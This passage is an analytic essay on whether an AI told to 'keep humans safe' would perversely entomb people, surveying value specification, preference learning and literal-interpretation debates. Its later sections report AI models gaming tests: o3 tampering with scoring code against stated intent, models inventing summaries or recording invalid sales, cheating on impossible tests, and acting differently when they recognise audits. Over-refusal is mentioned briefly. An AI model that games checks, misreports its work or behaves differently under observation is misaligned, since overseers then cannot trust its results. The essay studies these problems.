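The remaining definition is that people have a good life, which is what Armstrong wanted programmers to specify. It rules out the tombs, but only because "good life" already includes everything the other definitions left out, and philosophers disagree about what that is. One theory is that a person's life goes well when she gets what she desires, but people also desire things that have little to do with their own lives, such as a stranger's recovery from illness. The philosopher Jacob Barrett (2025) suggests counting only what a person desires for her own sake. If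 a mother wanted to keep her adult son away from all danger only for his sake, that desire would not count towards her own welfare. But this condition alone does not rule out the bunkers if an AI has rewired people to want, for their own sakes, to live in them.

A nearly complete definition of "safe" might not be good enough. *Value is Complex and Fragile* describes a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, and so replays one highly optimized experience forever. This is speculation, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes gives it some support.

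### Adding exceptions one at a time

Programmers might instead start with a rough definition and forbid each bad plan as they think of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) makes the best-known argument against this. A man in a wheelchair wants to get his mother out of a burning building. He has an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that makes a chosen outcome more probable by resetting time when it fails to occur. The device can't take instructions in English, so he sets it to favour futures in which his mother is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

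In the retelling in *Value is Complex and Fragile*, he eventually asks for her to be sitting unharmed in the chair beside him within ten minutes. Thirteen firemen rush in. One brings her out, and the other twelve die or suffer crippling injuries.

Each exception blocks one bad plan, and the list has no known end. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes "an entire human morality". Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI's instructions growing in the same way, from "don't kill anyone" to "don't imprison people" and then to protecting happiness, perceived liberty and free will. They add that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections to it, which may happen before the idea is safe.

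The argument depends on how strongly the Outcome Pump changes the odds of events that could have happened anyway. Suppose firefighters had a one-in-ten chance of rescuing the mother, and an explosion had a one-in-a-million chance of throwing her clear. The explosion becomes more likely than a rescue only if the settings favour it by more than 100,000 to one. A cautious user could choose milder settings, and the firefighters would then probably rescue the mother.

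Some AI researchers have proposed *quantilization*, in which an AI picks from a top fraction of its possible actions instead of always taking the best one. Krakovna and colleagues think this helps prevent side effects, although it does not measure them. Quantilization weakens the premise that the AI is a maximizer, but "safe" remains just as hard to define.

In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that people had misread the essay as predicting that AI would not understand human values. He said the essay's point was how much an AI would have to *want*.

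### Goertzel's objection

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, reviewing *Smarter Than Us* in *H+ Magazine*, praised the writing but found some of the core ideas "highly unrealistic". He doubted what he took to be Armstrong's view, that using analytic philosophy to formalize human values for an AI was likely to save the world.

Armstrong's reply was more modest than his line about solving nearly all of moral philosophy. He expected analysis to divide the problem into parts, such as keeping an AI's goals stable or reducing its impact, and to solve some of them at least partly, ideally in ways that would work for any AI design. He also expected it to give researchers a good understanding of the remaining gaps, and to expose hidden assumptions in other people's proposals so that researchers could discard the naive proposals. Goertzel then added an answer to the end of his review.

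The work on side effects supports Armstrong on this last point. The sushi test shows that "penalize change", though it sounds sensible, depends on the assumption that the AI is the only thing causing change. But Goertzel's doubt has also held up well. None of the definitions above is both complete and precise enough to build into a powerful AI, and developers of language models now write many of their safety rules in ordinary prose without formalizing the terms.

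### Learning what people want

A robot might not need a written definition of "safe" if it could learn what people want by watching them. Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, describes Stuart Russell's proposal for a robot whose only purpose is to make a person happy, but which starts out not knowing what she wants and learns by observing her. If she makes coffee every morning, it concludes that she values coffee and makes her some. Russell treats what people ask for as evidence of what they want, not as a definitive statement of it, so the robot would weigh the request "keep humans safe" against everything else people do.

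Russell and his colleagues showed that uncertainty about its objective also gives a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot gives a plan a 90 per cent chance of being worth 10 to people and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −1,000. Going ahead has an expected value of 9 − 100 = −91. If the robot announces the plan and lets people switch it off, they will stop it in the bad case, and the expected value rises to 9. A robot that was certain of its objective would gain nothing by giving people that choice. An uncertain AI would therefore announce the bunkers before building them, and people would stop it. This works only if people understand the plan and judge it correctly, and if the AI allows for the possibility that they hate it.

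Armstrong helped to find a limit to learning preferences from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), which he wrote with Sören Mindermann, treats behaviour as the result of two unknowns, what a person wants and how she turns wants into actions. Different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. A woman who drives to the beach may be a good planner who thinks the trip is worth the risk. She may instead care most about survival and be bad at pursuing it. She could even hate the beach and always choose the actions that serve her wants least. An AI that settled on the survival explanation would conclude that the bunker gives her what she wants.

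Watching her for longer does not help, because all three explanations predict everything she does. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some absurd pairs, including the perfectly perverse planner, are about as simple as any explanation can be. An AI therefore needs assumptions about how people make mistakes, which it cannot get from behaviour alone.

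Later work has accepted this and looked for the assumptions. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to make a program learn people's planning errors from data. In tests with simulated people, learning the errors could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the method required an approximate planner, which reduced accuracy by more than learning the errors improved it. Armstrong's own research agenda, which the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) introduces, leaves most of the inference to the AI but requires people to build in the right assumptions and definitions.

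The proof does not show that these assumptions are numerous or hard to state. People infer one another's wishes every day, presumably because they share enough of these assumptions. One assumption might be enough to rule out the bunkers, such as that adults who know the risks of driving and still drive to the beach every summer are not making a mistake.

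## Would a capable AI read the instruction so literally?

A common objection to the tombs is that an AI clever enough to build them would know that nobody wanted them. As an argument, it has three premises:

1. An AI that can confine all of humanity must be very good at understanding people and language.
2. An AI that understands language this well knows that people who say "keep humans safe" do not mean bunkers.
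3. An AI that knows people did not mean bunkers will not build them.

The first two claims are hard to dispute. To confine eight billion people, an AI would have to predict how they would resist, and it would probably have to deceive many of them. It could hardly do that if it couldn't understand a three-word instruction. Nearly all the disagreement is about the third claim.

### Loosemore's objection

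The AI researcher Richard Loosemore defended the objection at length in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The title refers to a scenario by Gary Marcus in *The New Yorker*, in which an all-powerful computer with the goal of maximizing human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore finds the scenario contradictory because the AI is supposedly too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet it believes that benevolence could mean forcing people into something they violently oppose. He writes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this.

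Loosemore blames an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, which holds that once an AI has reached a conclusion, it cannot consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong. But a superintelligent AI would know that its abstract concepts are imprecise, that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to cut its searches short. Its programmers could tell it that the drip plan is a perfect example of such an error, and the scenario works only if the AI answers "I don't care". Loosemore expects that an AI with this conflict in its design would notice it and redesign itself to take more context into account.

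Loosemore also suggests giving the AI code that checks its plans against what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this and warned that an AI with the goal of satisfying its programmers might rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore asks why an AI that must consult people before acting would rewire them before consulting them. His objection works if consulting them is a constraint on what the AI may do, but not if their approval is a quantity the AI tries to increase, because rewiring them increases it.

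### Knowing what people meant

In an online discussion of the paper, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a critic answered that Yudkowsky's argument does not require the AI to be certain of its conclusions. The AI would understand the programmers' protests and accept that they now regard its goal as a mistake. It would carry on because nothing in its design makes it pursue what they intended. The critic therefore accepts the first two premises and denies the third.

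The programmers could be objecting to a false belief or to an error in the objective itself. If the AI wrongly believes that the bunkers will not flood, it has good reason to heed a warning, since a flood would lower its score. But if the objective counts only survival, learning that people hate the bunkers doesn't affect any plan's score, so the AI has no reason to choose a different plan. Most of Loosemore's examples of fallibility concern beliefs, so an AI could accept them all and still build the bunkers. Blurred concepts are an exception, because if the objective contains the word "safe" rather than a count of survivors, an AI that is unsure what the word covers is also unsure of its objective.

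Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes a comparison from MIRI's 2017 research agenda. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but this has not led them to find contraceptives abhorrent. They understand the process that gave them their desires without adopting its purpose.

Barnett also quotes the best-known account of how an AI could end up in the same position, written by Rob Bensinger of MIRI in 2013. Bensinger imagined programmers writing a goal into a "seed", an early AI that later improves itself into a superintelligence. They cannot write "do what we mean", because the seed does not yet know what they mean, so they have to supply criteria in code, based on their imperfect understanding of human values. The superintelligence will understand those values better than the programmers did, but by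 then it judges every option, including a change of goal, by the criteria it started with.

Bensinger's account therefore assumes that programmers write the goal in code first and that the AI develops understanding later. Armstrong's example follows the same order, since his programmers define "human", "life" and "death" before the AI does anything.

### An AI that has to work out its goal

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that programmers could write a complex goal into an AI from the start. Even "maximize paper clips" doesn't settle whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody can use because all the people and paper have gone into making more of them. Programmers cannot answer every such question in advance, so the AI must learn its final goal.

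The AI needs a standard for deciding whether it has learned the right goal, but that standard then looks like its real goal. Petersen's proposed solution is coherence, in which the AI adjusts its goals and beliefs until they fit together, without treating any of them as fixed.

He argues that a coherent agent's plans must also fit those of its future self. In an example he takes from the philosopher Sharon Street, a woman doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. But she knows she will try to cancel when the day comes, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital.

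Petersen sees no sharp line between a future self and a descendant for software that can copy and rewrite itself. He applies the same reasoning to the past, and counts an AI's human designers as its predecessors. An AI still working out its goal would treat those designers' reasons as evidence about what the goal is. It would see that people want paper clips to hold paper, and make useful ones. An AI told to keep people safe would presumably ask why they wanted safety, and learn that they wanted it so they could lead lives that are impossible in a bunker.

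The argument is weakest where it moves from future selves to designers. An AI has a practical reason to agree with its future self, which will carry out its plans, but its designers have already finished their work. The contraceptive example shows that an agent can know where its desires came from and feel no duty to their source. Petersen himself gives only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, and he exempts goals simple enough to program exactly from his argument.

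Armstrong's AI may fall under this exemption if its programmers have fully defined their terms. The more of the definition an AI has to learn, the better Petersen's argument applies to it.

Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, makes the broader complaint that perverse instantiation counts against "certain simplistic approaches" to designing and instructing an AI, chiefly those that give it an explicit function to maximize. An AI might instead learn human values by interacting with people, although Goertzel grants that it could learn the wrong lessons. Bostrom had argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel replies that the laws of thermodynamics also permit a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, and that the relevant question is which minds engineers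 are likely to build and teach.

He is right that the possibility of something is little evidence of how likely it is. Premise 3 could be false as a general law and still hold for most of the AIs that people make, depending on how they make them.

Armstrong accepted an exception of this kind for a human mind copied into a computer, which would not misinterpret "keep humans safe". He told The Next Web that people would still have to constrain an extremely powerful human, but he thought they had more experience with that. The copy would understand English no better than a superintelligent AI would, so the relevant difference is that it starts out with human concerns. This fits Bensinger's account better than Armstrong's word "misinterpret", which suggests that the trouble lies in understanding the instruction.

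### Instructions in prose

Language models reverse the order that Bensinger assumed. A model such as GPT-4 learns from an enormous amount of text before anyone gives it a task. Someone then states the task in ordinary prose, and the model interprets it using what it has learned, so nobody has to define "human" in code.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) base an optimistic argument on this in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls on a language model to plan and act, and keeps its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in a file. If someone tells it to put the red Lego blocks on top of the blue ones, it will not just turn a red block upside down, because the model interprets the instruction in its ordinary sense. People can add limits such as "Do not harm humans" in the same way. They can also read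 the file, where a plan to dig bunkers would be visible.

To estimate the effect, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from figures by Joe Carlsmith, who studies risks from AI. Given human-level AI, Carlsmith multiplies four probabilities, each of which assumes the ones before it:

- 0.4 that safe systems are much harder to build than comparable unsafe ones
- 0.65 that some systems meet conditions that lead them to seek power
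- 0.4 that this permanently disempowers humanity
- 0.95 that the result is an existential catastrophe

The product is about 10 per cent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third figures by ten and halve the second, which reduces the product to about 0.05 per cent. With milder cuts they get 1.9 per cent, nearly forty times as much. They offer both calculations as illustrations, and the result depends heavily on the size of the cuts.

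A larger difficulty is that the agent's behavior depends on the tendencies the language model acquired in training, as well as on the goal in the file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that the model has no information that its outputs are steering an agent, and so has no reason to slant them. That answer was reasonable for the early agents they describe, which called on a general-purpose model from outside, but it is much less reasonable for models that developers train to carry out long tasks themselves.

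Barnett drew a narrower lesson from GPT-4, that specifying what people value is easier than MIRI's researchers had thought. He separates this problem from that of making an AI pursue those values, and argues that the researchers had treated both as hard. His evidence is that anyone can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected AIs to be unable to understand them.

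Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the difficulty lies in an AI's preferences, and that putting human values into its model of the world does not put them into its preferences. He later added this point to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Bensinger wrote that a program could also phone a stranger and ask what is good, and that nobody would call this progress on the problem. Another commenter found the comparison unfair because a stranger is slower than the AI and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the AI's own reasoning.

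Barnett's proposal is more promising for an AI that considers a few ordinary plans than for a maximizer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a language model judges plans and wrongly approves one in every million terrible plans. Testers who tried it on 5,000 terrible plans would probably find no mistakes. But an AI that searched through a billion terrible plans would find about 1,000 that the model approved, and it would choose one of them if that plan scored higher than every good plan. In the same discussion, Vojta Kovarik asked more generally whether a model's concern for people's preferences would survive much stronger optimization.

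An AI may not need a complete set of human values to avoid entombing people. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that the aim should be AI that follows instructions safely, and that this aim tolerates more error than giving an AI long-term goals of its own. Such an AI most needs a dependable motive to reject "options for rogue behavior". With that motive, it would refuse to seize the power it needed to build the bunkers, even if its idea of a good life was slightly wrong.

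Developers now also describe the conduct they want in prose. Anthropic's constitution describes how its Claude models should behave. They should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and care about people's long-term well-being while respecting their right to make their own decisions. Under OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, models should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. Either document would rule out the bunkers. But such a document helps only with the second premise, by making clear what people meant, and whether a model acts on it depends on training.

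### Evidence from reward hacking

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports cases in which a model recognised what people wanted and did something else. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 programming and research tasks. On one large set of tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs, typically by interfering with the code that scored its work. On a second set it cheated in about 30 per cent of runs, perhaps because it could read the whole scoring function there, and on one task it cheated in every run.

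After o3 planned to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR contrasts this with the boat-racing program that drove in circles without any understanding of what a race was for. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably judged that its cheating was what the user intended, so those cases may be failures of understanding. The "no" answers also came after the plan, so they show that o3 could recognise the problem, but not that it had considered the user's intention before acting.

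METR then changed the prompt for one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When METR presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs. METR concedes that the story was contrived and that o3 might act differently if it believed the stakes were real. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who attempted its tasks, who were paid more for better scores.

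A later rerun, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, found the same behaviour in all ten runs of one task. Its author suspected that o3 had simply not understood what to do. The results of METR's changes to the prompt are evidence against this explanation, at least for the task where METR tried them.

These results count against Loosemore's claim that scenarios like the drip are logically incoherent. A system can evidently state what people meant and still act against it, so premise 3 is not logically necessary. The results also do not fit Bensinger's account. Nobody wrote a faulty objective into o3 by hand, and a system that cheats in 0.7 per cent of runs is not single-mindedly maximizing a score. More likely, o3 learned to cheat because its training rewarded high scores, including some that it got by cheating.

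*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested that cause more directly, using eight settings built so that a model could score well by doing something its users did not want. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty, and the scoring code checks little more than the format of the answers. Some models invented a summary of the missing article. In another, a model short of its sales quota can reach it by recording invalid sales. Every leading model tested, all from 2025, gamed at least some of the settings.

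They also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had trained the second model from the first using reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed the settings more often in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. Part of this increase reflects the second models' greater ability, because some of the first models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Unlike in METR's test, explicit instructions not to exploit a setting substantially reduced the behaviour, but they did not eliminate it.

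In one setting, the prompt tells the model that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. A model that chooses that answer is not clearly refusing to comply, because it might reasonably think it is doing as asked. It is harder to excuse the invented summary in that way.

Greater capability does not seem to solve the problem. NIST, the US standards agency, describes work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who made impossible versions of common tests so that a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. NIST does not try to judge whether a model understood that a solution was unwelcome, so these figures alone don't show whether the models misunderstood what was wanted or disobeyed.

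All these tests concern models that cut corners on a task, whereas Armstrong's AI protects people far more than they want. The tests are relevant to his example only as evidence about premise 3. Over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests, is more similar to the example, but it leaves people free to ignore the model.

For newer models, the evidence is harder to interpret because they more often recognise a test. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In November, cheema's post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) discussed the figures for the next model, Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states to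 review transcripts of automated audits. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, they found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. According to cheema, the company gives little or no estimate of how far Mythos 5.2 departs from this, or in which direction. Mythos 5.2's good conduct in an audit could therefore come from concern for what people want, or from correctly guessing what the auditors were looking for.
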